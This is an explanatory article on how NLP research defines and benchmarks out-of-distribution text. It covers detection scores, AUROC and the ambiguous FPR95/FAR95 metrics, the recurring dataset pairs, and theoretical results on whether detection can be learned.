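# What Counts as Out-of-Distribution in NLP: Missing Definitions and Arbitrary Dataset Pairs

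## What does "out of distribution" mean for a system that reads text?

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, call a text out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than some reference collection, usually the texts a system learned from. Texts from the same source are in-distribution (ID). The distinction matters because classifiers tend to fail on data unlike their training data, often giving wrong answers with high confidence, as Hendrycks and Gimpel observed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

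Suppose a classifier trained to label movie reviews positive or negative is given a review of a novel, a news report about a flood, and a pair of sentences, "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and "A musician is performing". It will label each input positive or negative. On a strict reading, all three are OOD because none is a movie review. Yet the novel review does express a sentiment, and the classifier may well label it correctly. Neither label is correct for the flood report. The sentence pair comes from a different task, deciding whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), and hardly anyone would submit it to a sentiment classifier.

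Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, complained that NLP research had no agreed, rigorous definition of OOD examples and relied on "arbitrary dataset pairs from different tasks". They asked for a more explicit definition, or at least for researchers to state which types of OOD example a detector should catch.

### Distributions and samples

Statisticians describe a source of data by a probability distribution. If *x* is a text and *y* is its label, *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the source produces that text with that label. A movie-review site, for example, is likely to produce a favourable review full of words like "plot" and "cast", and very unlikely to produce a recipe labelled "negative". A training set is a finite sample of text–label pairs from the distribution.

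Developers normally test a system on further pairs from the same source. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues noted in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) that most NLP evaluation assumes training and test examples are independent and identically distributed. Lang, Zheng and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) and point out that real use often violates it.

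Arora and colleagues state the detection problem as deciding whether a new text is a sample from *p*(*x*, *y*). This is hard to check because nobody has access to *p* itself, only to a sample, and a text doesn't reliably show where it came from. For example, "It drags in the middle but the ending is superb" could describe a film or a novel. Experimenters therefore use datasets in place of distributions, so texts from a movie review dataset count as ID and texts from some other dataset count as OOD. Others define OOD differently. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, for instance, call a text OOD when its probability under the ID distribution falls below a cut-off, so a sufficiently odd but genuine movie review would count as OOD.

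Whether a text is OOD also depends on which distribution it is compared with. Developers usually start with a language model trained on a large general collection of text (pretraining) and then train it further on a small labelled dataset (fine-tuning). In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) specify that "ID" refers to the small dataset, not the pretraining text. A review of a novel can therefore be OOD for the task even if the model was pretrained on thousands of such reviews.

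### Detecting and generalising

OOD generalisation means performing the task correctly on OOD text. OOD detection means deciding whether an input is OOD, so that the system can abstain or refer the input to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues say a model should generalise whenever it can and detect examples that belong to none of its training classes. On that view, it should generalise to the novel review and detect that the flood report is OOD.

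Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a model trained to summarise news that is given a cooking recipe. An out-of-distribution detector would let the system tell the user that it cannot produce a summary. They also cite earlier work in which a summariser trained on BBC articles tended to output "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN.

Generalising to OOD texts and detecting them need different tests. A generalisation test measures accuracy on OOD texts, so those texts need correct labels for the task. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model to judge premise–hypothesis pairs from telephone conversations, where it reached 81.4% accuracy, and then tested it on pairs from letters (82.3%) and face-to-face conversations (80.8%). A detection test needs no task labels for the OOD texts, so experimenters can use any collection of writing they choose, which makes these tests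 easy to build.

The two aims can also conflict. If the classifier handles novel reviews well, a detector that rejects them makes the system less useful. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting the model may be better than detection in such cases. In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) defend rejection where safety is at stake, arguing that accuracy tends to drop on such texts and a wrong prediction has serious consequences. Which view is right depends on how serious an error would be and how far accuracy falls, and neither can be determined from the text.

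### From score to threshold

In a typical detection experiment, the experimenter picks one dataset as ID, trains a model on part of it, and declares a second dataset OOD. The detector then computes a score *s*(*x*) for each held-out ID text and each OOD text. It accepts a text *x* as ID if *s*(*x*) ≥ γ and flags it as OOD otherwise. By convention, the experimenter sets the threshold γ so that 95% of ID texts pass. The detector does well if the two sets of scores lie far apart. Most methods differ only in how they compute *s*.

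The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one across the known classes, and MSP is the largest of them:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \; p(y = k \mid x)$$

If the sentiment classifier gives 0.97 to "positive" and 0.03 to "negative", the score is 0.97. With two classes, the score can never fall below 0.5, and the classifier cannot answer "neither". A high score does not guarantee that the input resembles the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this kind of score measures uncertainty about which known label to assign, while a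 detector is supposed to determine whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a lukewarm movie review is hard to label even though it is ID, and a rapturous review of a novel is easy to label even though it is OOD.

The perplexity score ignores the labels and asks how improbable the text is. A language model trained on the ID texts assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity and the score built on it are

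$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big), \qquad s_{\text{PPL}}(x) = \frac{1}{\text{PPL}(x)}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is 0.25, so the perplexity is 4 and the score is 0.25. Averaging over tokens matters because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every added token. When Arora and colleagues used the unaveraged probability with long reviews as ID and short ones as OOD, the short reviews received higher probabilities and detection failed almost completely.

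A distance score uses the embedding of a text, the list of numbers by which a model represents it internally. Let *z* be the embedding of *x*, μ<sub>c</sub> the mean embedding of the ID texts in class *c*, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how ID embeddings spread around those means. The Mahalanobis version of the score is

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

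The matrix Σ<sup>−1</sup> gives less weight to directions in which ID texts vary a lot. In one dimension, with mean 10 and variance 4, an embedding of 14 has a squared distance of 16/4 = 4 and a score of −4. The nearest-neighbour version drops the class means and uses the score −‖*z* − *z*<sub>k</sub>‖, where *z*<sub>k</sub> is the *k*-th closest ID embedding and all embeddings are scaled to length one. According to Li and colleagues, this family of methods also addresses a substitute question, which is whether the model's features for an input are far from its features for the training texts. If training never required the model to distinguish novels from films, it may give both similar features.

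The direction of the score is worth checking when comparing formulas across papers, because some are printed with a sign that conflicts with the paper's own scoring rule. Uppaal and colleagues print the Mahalanobis formula without its minus sign, which under their threshold rule would accept the most distant texts as in-distribution. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, treat high scores as OOD but print a minus sign that reverses the ranking. Both are probably typos in the papers rather than errors in the code.

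### AUROC and two error rates with one name

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If 99 texts in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no OOD texts. Researchers therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random ID text scores higher than a random OOD text, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

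With five texts on each side one can work it out by hand. Here are the MSP scores of two imaginary detectors.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| ID scores | 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.89 |
| OOD scores | 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55 | 0.96, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55 |
| AUROC | 84% | 84% |
| OOD texts accepted when ID texts pass | 80% | 20% |
| ID texts flagged when OOD texts are caught | 20% | 80% |

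The five ID texts and five OOD texts make 25 pairs. In detector A, the four highest ID scores each exceed all five OOD scores, which gives 20 pairs where the ID text scores higher. The remaining ID score, 0.60, exceeds only the 0.55, so the total is 21 out of 25, or 84%. Detector B also has 21, because its 0.98 exceeds all five OOD scores and its other four ID scores exceed four each.

The other common measure requires a detector to classify at least 95% of one group correctly and reports its error rate on the other group. With only five texts in each group, "at least 95%" means all five. For detector A to accept every ID text, the threshold must drop to 0.60, and the detector then also accepts four of the five OOD texts, an error rate of 80%. If it must instead catch every OOD text, the threshold rises to just above 0.88, and the detector wrongly rejects only the ID text at 0.60, an error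 rate of 20%. For detector B, the first error rate is 20% and the second is 80%.

Published work uses both versions. Arora and colleagues, following Hendrycks and colleagues, count the ID texts that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD texts. Uppaal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues count the OOD texts that it wrongly accepts when 95% of ID texts pass. Some papers call the measure FPR95, for false positive rate, and others FAR95, for false alarm rate, but the name doesn't show which version a paper uses. Arora and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both write FAR95 and mean opposite things by it. Figures from the two groups of papers cannot be compared directly, and converting one into the other requires the underlying scores. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the groups and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged.

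The versions also differ in practice. A developer can use ID texts alone to set a threshold before release that passes 95% of them, but setting one that catches 95% of OOD texts requires a sample of future OOD texts, which the developer normally lacks. A detector with a good AUROC can also have a high error rate of either sort. In one comparison by Uppaal and colleagues, with newsgroup messages as ID and movie reviews as OOD, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 93.5% but still accepted 71.3% of the reviews.

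### The datasets that recur

The same few datasets turn up in most of these experiments, sometimes as ID and sometimes as OOD.

| Dataset | What it contains |
|---|---|
| SST-2 | Short excerpts from expert movie reviews, labelled positive or negative |
| IMDB | Full-length movie reviews by amateurs, with the same two labels |
| Yelp | Customer reviews of restaurants and other businesses |
| 20 Newsgroups | About 20,000 messages on 20 subjects, such as motorcycles and space |
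| SNLI | Premise–hypothesis pairs labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction |
| MNLI | Pairs with the same three labels, from ten genres including fiction and telephone talk |
| RTE | Premise–hypothesis pairs from news and Wikipedia, labelled entailment or not |
| Multi30K | Image descriptions for English–German translation; detection tests use the English side |
| WMT16 | Sentences for English–German translation; again only the English side |
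| News Category | HuffPost news items in 41 subject classes |
| CLINC150 | Requests to a dialogue system, sorted by the user's intent, plus a set of out-of-scope requests |

Without a definition, researchers can apply "OOD" differently to the same pair of datasets, as they do with SST-2 and IMDB. Both contain movie reviews with the same two labels, but Chen and colleagues report average lengths of 19 and 230 tokens respectively. Zhou and colleagues don't consider the two OOD to each other because they serve the same task, but they do consider any two of their classification datasets OOD if they were built for different tasks. Chen and colleagues use the pair to test detection, so a detector trained on SST-2 makes an error each time it accepts an IMDB review. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to test generalisation, where the classifier should label that same review correctly.

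## How did pairs of unrelated datasets become the usual test?

In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel listed "the designation of standard tasks and evaluation metrics" for detection research among their contributions, and they hoped other researchers would adopt the tasks. They got most of their OOD examples by reusing existing datasets. For instance, they tested a classifier of handwritten digits on handwritten characters that were not digits. They ran seven tests on text, all using maximum softmax probability as the score.

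| Task | ID texts | OOD texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDB movie reviews | Customer reviews of products | 95% |
| Sentiment | IMDB movie reviews | Snippets from professional movie reviews | 94% |
| Topic | 15 subjects of 20 Newsgroups | The other 5 subjects | 75% |
| Topic | 6 subjects of Reuters news | 2 other subjects | 92% |
| Topic | 40 subjects of Reuters news | 12 other subjects | 95% |
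| Part-of-speech tagging | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Tweets | 80% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | *Wall Street Journal* articles | Weblogs | 61% |

None of these is a cross-task pair. A sentiment classifier can label a product review correctly, and a part-of-speech tagger, which marks each word as a noun, verb and so on, can tag a tweet. Hendrycks and Gimpel called all seven OOD, even though only the subjects withheld from training leave a classifier with no correct answer to give.

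The tagger's average confidence was 93% on words from weblogs and 81% on words from tweets, so its confidence hardly separated weblogs from newspaper articles. Hendrycks and Gimpel explained that weblogs are closer in style to newswire than tweets are, and in a footnote they called weblogs "atypically close to the training distribution". This is plausible, but they judged the closeness by eye. Someone else could look at the same 61% and conclude that the detector had failed, or that weblogs should never have counted as OOD for this tagger. AUROC cannot settle the matter, because it is calculated from ID and OOD labels that the experimenter assigns by choosing the datasets. By calling weblogs atypically close, Hendrycks and Gimpel in effect conceded that being OOD is a matter of degree, although their test treats it as a yes-or-no question.

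### From product reviews to image captions

Cross-task pairs appear in the next paper of this line. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed showing a classifier some unfamiliar data during training. They took a trained classifier and fine-tuned it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};f(x'))\big]$$

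Here *f*<sub>y</sub>(*x*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, so the first term trains the classifier to label ID texts correctly. The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output on an outlier *x*′. It is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes, such as 0.5 and 0.5 for a sentiment classifier. The weight λ was 1 for text, and the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia.

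Outlier exposure is only useful if a classifier trained on Wikipedia outliers also becomes less confident on other unfamiliar text, so the researchers used about twice as many test sets as most earlier papers. They trained three text classifiers, one each on 20 Newsgroups, SST (the movie-review collection behind SST-2) and TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they seek. They then tested each classifier on ten other collections: SNLI hypotheses, IMDB, Multi30K, WMT16, Yelp, and five parts of the English Web Treebank (question-and-answer posts, emails, newsgroup messages, reviews and weblogs). This meant that the sentiment classifier was supposed to reject image captions. Outlier exposure raised the sentiment classifier's average AUROC from 61.6% to 89.3%.

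Some of the thirty combinations are odd because the OOD dataset resembles the in-distribution one. The paper's appendix describes IMDB as having "similar statistics to those of SST", yet the test counted IMDB reviews as OOD for the SST classifier. Outlier exposure raised the detector's AUROC on this pair from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 85.9%, which means that the classifier had become less confident about movie reviews it could probably have labelled. The test also counted newsgroup messages from the treebank as OOD for the newsgroup classifier, although a treebank message about motorcycles would belong to one of the classifier's 20 subjects.

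Hendrycks and colleagues removed this sort of overlap in their 2020 study of pretrained models. For detection, they tested SST-2 classifiers against 20 Newsgroups, WMT16, Multi30K, RTE and SNLI, and they moved IMDB and Yelp to the half of the study that measured generalisation. The change fits their rule that a model should generalise where it can. A bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, had an AUROC of 17% on 20 Newsgroups, so it was usually more confident about newsgroup messages than about the movie reviews it was built to classify. RoBERTa, a large pretrained model, scored 90% on the same pair.

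To test generalisation, the authors either split a dataset by its metadata or paired it with a similar one. Some of these splits, like the one between telephone conversations and letters, barely affected accuracy. BERT, another pretrained model, was trained on reviews of American restaurants and scored 90.8% on reviews of American restaurants and 92.0% on reviews of Japanese ones. Other splits lowered performance much more. When RoBERTa was trained to rate how similar two headlines are, the correlation between its ratings and human ones fell from 0.91 to 0.76 on sentences from a different set of news texts.

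The shift may not always explain the change in accuracy. On questions about news articles, a BERT model trained on CNN lost 6.6 points when tested on the *Daily Mail*, but one trained on the *Daily Mail* gained 3.6 points on CNN. The authors suggest that the CNN questions are easier. They separate splits with significant drops from those with minor drops only in the appendix, based on the results. The same paper uses "OOD" for both a review of a Japanese restaurant given to a model trained on reviews of American ones and a premise–hypothesis pair given to a sentiment classifier.

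### How later papers inherited the pairs

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues still saw no well-established benchmark for text, so they extended the list from 2020. They required that OOD texts belong to none of the ID classes, and checked this by reading label descriptions and inspecting samples. SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC served as ID datasets. They paired each of these with the others built for a different task, and with RTE, MNLI, Multi30K and WMT16, for a total of 26 pairs.

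They did not use the entailment datasets as ID because they found it hard to say what would be OOD. The labels entailment, neutral and contradiction together cover every possible relation between two sentences. Under their criterion, no sentence pair could be OOD for a model with those three labels, however strange the sentences.

In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) adopted this benchmark, again citing a lack of consensus. Their one change was to count IMDB and SST-2 as OOD to each other, on the grounds that the two differ in background features. This added two combinations to the existing 26. They had started with a different benchmark, designed to keep semantic and background shifts apart, but could not reproduce its baseline results even after contacting its authors.

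Earlier comparisons mostly relied on a single trained model, so Colombo and colleagues varied the random seed, the length of training and the pretrained model, and drew their conclusions from over 51,000 configurations. This protects against a lucky training run but not against an unrepresentative choice of datasets, because all the configurations use the same eight.

The table shows which collections the four papers counted as OOD for a classifier trained on SST or SST-2.

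| Collection | Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020 | Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | Colombo and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| WMT16 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 20 Newsgroups | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RTE | no | yes | yes | yes |
| SNLI | yes | yes | no | no |
| MNLI | no | no | yes | yes |
| TREC | no | no | yes | yes |
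| IMDB | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yelp | yes | no | no | no |
| English Web Treebank | yes | no | no | no |

Only Multi30K and WMT16 appear in every column, and neither has class labels. IMDB, the dataset most like the training data, is included, then omitted, then included again.

Uppaal and colleagues were still pairing newsgroup messages with movie reviews in 2023. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses SST-2 as OOD data and compares it with artificial movie reviews generated for the same purpose. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a paper on models that process program code, describes the usual OOD data in vision and language research as either "a completely different dataset" or withheld classes. It also describes detection in those fields as comparatively well defined, although Arora, Huang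 and He had complained of the opposite four years earlier.

Researchers have also applied the recipe to new datasets. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) treats the safety of large language models as an OOD detection problem. Its ID data are about 40,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, three collections of instructions for AI assistants. Its OOD data come from other benchmarks, including CivilComments (comments on online platforms), several hate-speech datasets and collections of adversarial prompts. When set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in one hate-speech dataset, its detector wrongly flagged 3.5% of safe texts, compared with 61.7% for the best competing method.

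In these tests, though, the harmful texts come from the outside benchmark and the safe ones from Ganguly and colleagues' own ID collections, so the two groups differ in origin as well as harm. A detector could do well on CivilComments partly by distinguishing comments from instructions. Ganguly and colleagues have some evidence against this worry, since they also report 75% fewer refusals of harmless requests than traditional methods on a benchmark designed to measure such refusals.

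### Requests that an assistant cannot serve

Researchers working on dialogue systems had a more practical notion of OOD. An assistant that books flights or sets alarms supports a fixed list of intents, and users sometimes ask for something else. Arora and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking system that is asked for meal vouchers. Datasets such as CLINC150 and ROSTD supply these requests, usually called "out-of-scope" or "out-of-domain".

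Anyone who knows what the assistant can do can check whether such a request is out of scope. The decision doesn't depend on the source of the text, since the same customer might ask for a flight and a voucher within a minute, in the same style. The developer also knows from the label that the assistant should decline or pass the customer to a person. If the developer later adds vouchers, the same sentence becomes in-scope.

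This approach only works for a system with a list of functions. It also leaves out supported requests in unfamiliar wording, which an assistant may handle just as badly. The closest dataset test withholds some classes from training, as Hendrycks and Gimpel did with newsgroups. Zhou and colleagues also ran such a test, withholding one class at a time. Their best method averaged an AUROC of 99.5% across the cross-task pairs in their main benchmark, but only reached 78.5% on 20 Newsgroups and 76.6% on TREC when a class was withheld. Hendrycks and Gimpel reached 75% on newsgroups five years earlier with a far simpler classifier, although they withheld five subjects instead of one.

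### The case for cross-task pairs

Cross-task pairs take little work to set up because the datasets are public and nobody has to write or annotate new examples, whereas an out-of-scope test needs requests collected for a particular assistant. Many papers also use the same pairs, so a new method can be compared with old ones as long as the papers use the same error rate and the same list of datasets.

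The labels are also fairly uncontroversial. Researchers disagree about whether an IMDB review is OOD for an SST-2 classifier, but few would insist that "A man is playing a guitar on stage" has a correct sentiment label. Calling the pairs "arbitrary" is therefore a little unfair to Zhou and colleagues, who stated a criterion and checked samples against it. The criterion rules out unsuitable pairs, but it is no reason to choose image captions over the many other texts that would satisfy it.

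Perhaps the best argument for these pairs is that they work as a minimum check. A detector that can't tell newsgroup messages from movie reviews is not ready for use, and the bag-of-words classifier's 17% shows that real systems have failed at this. The easy test is still useful for detectors that succeed on difficult examples. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich gave more weight to difficult outliers in training, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on crude ones such as noise. But passing the check proves little, as the gap between 99.5% and 78.5% shows.

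### Do users send inputs meant for another task?

Arora and colleagues object that cross-task inputs hardly ever occur, so they left such pairs out of their experiments. They argue that users typically know what a system is for, so few will give a sentiment classifier an entailment problem. Neither they nor the papers that rely on these pairs provide usage data.

AUROC does not depend on how often OOD inputs occur, but their frequency matters a great deal in practice. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 inputs are meant for another task, and that the threshold lets 95% of ID texts pass. The detector will then flag about 500 ID texts. Even if it also catches all ten inputs meant for another task, only about 2% of its warnings will be correct. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with one OOD example for every five ID examples, and the same detector would look far more useful on that mixture.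 If Arora and colleagues are right about how rare inputs meant for another task are, a detector for them might not be worth running unless mistakes have very serious consequences.

Their reasoning is most convincing when a person deliberately chooses a tool for a task, and weaker when software passes text along automatically. For example, a company that runs a sentiment classifier on everything typed into its feedback form will also receive job applications, spam and questions about opening hours, even if the form asks only for feedback.

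It is weaker still for chat interfaces, which accept anything a user types. For a general assistant, almost no request is out of scope. If a business has set the assistant up for a narrow purpose, off-topic requests are likely to be common, and Ganguly and colleagues list "off-topic queries" among the inputs their detector should catch. But someone who asks a bank's assistant for homework help will write an ordinary question, which will resemble the bank's usual traffic much more than an image caption resembles a movie review.

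## Which definitions have been proposed, and where do they disagree?

Most papers start from some version of "not drawn from *p*", where *p* is the training distribution. Arora and colleagues define *p* over texts and labels together, while Uppaal and colleagues define it over texts alone. Under both definitions, whether a text is out-of-distribution depends on its source, so the same sentence can be in-distribution when it comes from one source and out-of-distribution when it comes from another.

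Suppose that "It was better than I expected" accounts for 3 in a million movie reviews and 2 in a million book reviews. If a movie-review classifier receives equal numbers of both, an input with exactly these words has a 40% chance of being a book review. If only one input in ten is a book review, the chance falls to about 7%. In general,

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x)=\frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{\text{out}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

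where α is the share of inputs that are OOD. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, derive an equivalent formula. A detector has to treat identical sentences identically, so it will misjudge some of them however good it is. The formula also requires *p*<sub>out</sub>, the distribution of the OOD texts, and "not drawn from *p*" leaves that almost completely open.

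Three years after Arora and colleagues complained about the missing definition, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, that even the theoretical papers lacked one. They proposed that a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the reference distribution has practically none. Taken literally, this means that the two never overlap, so the single shared sentence above would stop book reviews from being OOD. The benchmark itself uses a different rule, which counts drawings of dogs as ID for a classifier trained on photographs because "dog" is a familiar label. Under the formal definition, those drawings could be OOD if the photographs never include drawings.

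### Impossible, improbable and atypical texts

Some researchers define OOD by the probability of the input. The strictest version counts a text as OOD only if *p*(*x*) = 0, meaning it lies outside the distribution's support. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find this plausible for some image datasets. They argue that one would not expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles, however many pictures one drew, but they concede that nobody can test this assumption. The assumption is less plausible for text, since people use the same short sentences everywhere and can paste almost anything into a review site. A language model can't be used to test it either, because its softmax gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero.

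Hofmann and colleagues use a looser version, a cut-off on *p*(*x*). Zhang and Wischik object that this detects outliers, which are not the same as OOD data. If the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD data follow one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, the average log density under the ID distribution is about −1.42 for ID data and −0.92 for OOD data. The OOD values cluster around zero, where the ID density is highest, so a cut-off would flag more ID values than OOD ones. Something similar can happen with text. Arora and colleagues observed that repetition greatly raises the probability a language model assigns to a text, so a review that repeats one phrase could look more "in-distribution" than a carefully written one.

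The typicality version flags texts that are too predictable as well as texts that are too surprising. For a sequence *x* of *n* parts, it requires

$$H(P)-\varepsilon \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) \;\le\; H(P)+\varepsilon$$

where *H*(*P*) is the entropy, the average surprise per part. For text, the middle term is the logarithm of perplexity. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, start from the observation that the typical set and the region of highest density may not coincide. A biased coin shows why. If it lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Yet there are so many sequences with about 75 heads that one of them nearly always turns up, and 100 heads almost never does.

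Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think the typical set is an arbitrary boundary. One could replace a single 75-head sequence in it with the sequence of 100 heads. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, but an ordinary-looking sequence would now be OOD.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also disagree with Zhang and Wischik about why the low-probability rule fails in practice. Image models trained on animals and vehicles give higher probabilities to house numbers than to animals and vehicles. Zhang and Wischik regard this as expected behaviour, as in the example with two normal distributions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute it to errors in the model. They imagine an ID source with a million equally probable items and an OOD source with ten thousand different ones. If a model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the OOD items, each OOD item gets a probability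 of 1 in a million, and each ID item gets 0.99 in a million. The model would generate ID items 99% of the time and still rank every OOD item above every ID item. With real text, nobody knows the true *p*, so it is hard to tell which explanation applies to a particular failure.

Zhang and Wischik propose comparing the ID and OOD distributions, using the ratio *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*)/*p*<sub>out</sub>(*x*) as the score. By a standard theorem in statistics, no other score has a higher AUROC when both distributions are known. Since *p*<sub>out</sub> is normally unknown, a detector needs a stand-in. They show that many existing scores contain one implicitly, so choosing a score also means making an assumption about OOD text. Scoring by *p*(*x*) alone assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs. Scoring by a classifier's uncertainty assumes that they resemble ID inputs but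 include more ambiguous cases.

### What the impossibility results prove

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that every detector has OOD distributions on which it does no better than guessing. The proof relies on a detector reducing each text to one number. Suppose a source produces four reviews, A, B, C and D, equally often, and a detector scores A and B at 0.9 and C and D at 0.6. A second source produces only A and C, also equally often. The two distributions differ, but in both, half the texts score 0.9 and half score 0.6. Any threshold will flag the same proportion of each, so the AUROC is 50%. Such a source exists for any score that gives different texts the same number.

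The failure is harmless in this example because A and C are ordinary reviews. The second source is OOD only because "not drawn from *p*" covers any difference between distributions, including a change in how often familiar texts appear. The failure would matter if the texts with matching scores were instead image captions that a sentiment classifier labels as confidently as real reviews. The proof applies equally to both cases. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers must specify which OOD distributions they care about.

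Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask whether an algorithm can learn detection from ID examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm *A* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}}R_D(h)\Big]\le \epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

for every pair *D* of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. Here *S* is a sample of *n* labelled ID examples, *R*<sub>D</sub> is the expected error on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs, and 𝓗 is the set of classifiers that the algorithm can choose from. With enough ID examples, the algorithm must come close to the best classifier in the set, and the same rate of progress must hold for every pair.

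If every possible pair is allowed, no algorithm can do this, except in trivial cases. One obstacle is overlap, since a sentence like "It was better than I expected" could appear in a movie review or a book review. The best way to treat it depends on how many inputs are book reviews, which can't be learned from a sample of movie reviews.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without the overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for sets of classifiers with a finite VC dimension. VC dimension measures how flexible a set of classifiers is, and a finite value normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning works. No matter how many movie reviews the training data contain, an unfamiliar text could still be either a rare kind of movie review or a text from the OOD source.

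They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. For standard fully connected networks with no overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of just ten tokens, so the guarantee probably has little practical value for text. When there are finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each of them, a single classifier can do nearly as well as possible on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.

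Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement by letting the necessary number of examples depend on the particular distribution. Even then, a lack of overlap between ID and OOD inputs is not enough, but a gap between them helps. If every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input, an algorithm can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an OOD input, and it will wrongly reject fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. A nearest-neighbour detector does something similar with embeddings. But the guarantee requires a gap between the ID and OOD embeddings, and nothing ensures that a model will place book reviews far from movie reviews.

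These results concern guarantees that hold for every distribution in some large family, so they don't show that a particular detector must fail on a particular dataset pair. They are compatible with a test by Uppaal and colleagues in which a detector accepted 95% of newsgroup messages and none of the premise–hypothesis pairs from RTE. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a gap. The proof by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also applies only to judging one input at a time. With a thousand texts known to come from the same source, one could notice that A and C keep appearing while B and D never do.

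### Changes in texts, labels and meanings

One way to limit the possibilities is to specify what may change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012), in *A Unifying View on Dataset Shift in Classification*, brought order to a confused set of names for such changes. The usual distinctions are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{covariate shift:}\quad & p(x)\ \text{changes}, && p(y\mid x)\ \text{stays the same}\\
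\text{label shift:}\quad & p(y)\ \text{changes}, && p(x\mid y)\ \text{stays the same}\\
\text{concept shift:}\quad & p(y\mid x)\ \text{changes}, && p(x)\ \text{stays the same}
\end{aligned}$$

Moving from movie reviews to book reviews is roughly a covariate shift, since the texts change but words of praise remain positive. A bad year for films produces a label shift, because more reviews than usual are negative. A concept shift occurs when a slang word changes from an insult to a compliment, so that the same review should now get the opposite label.

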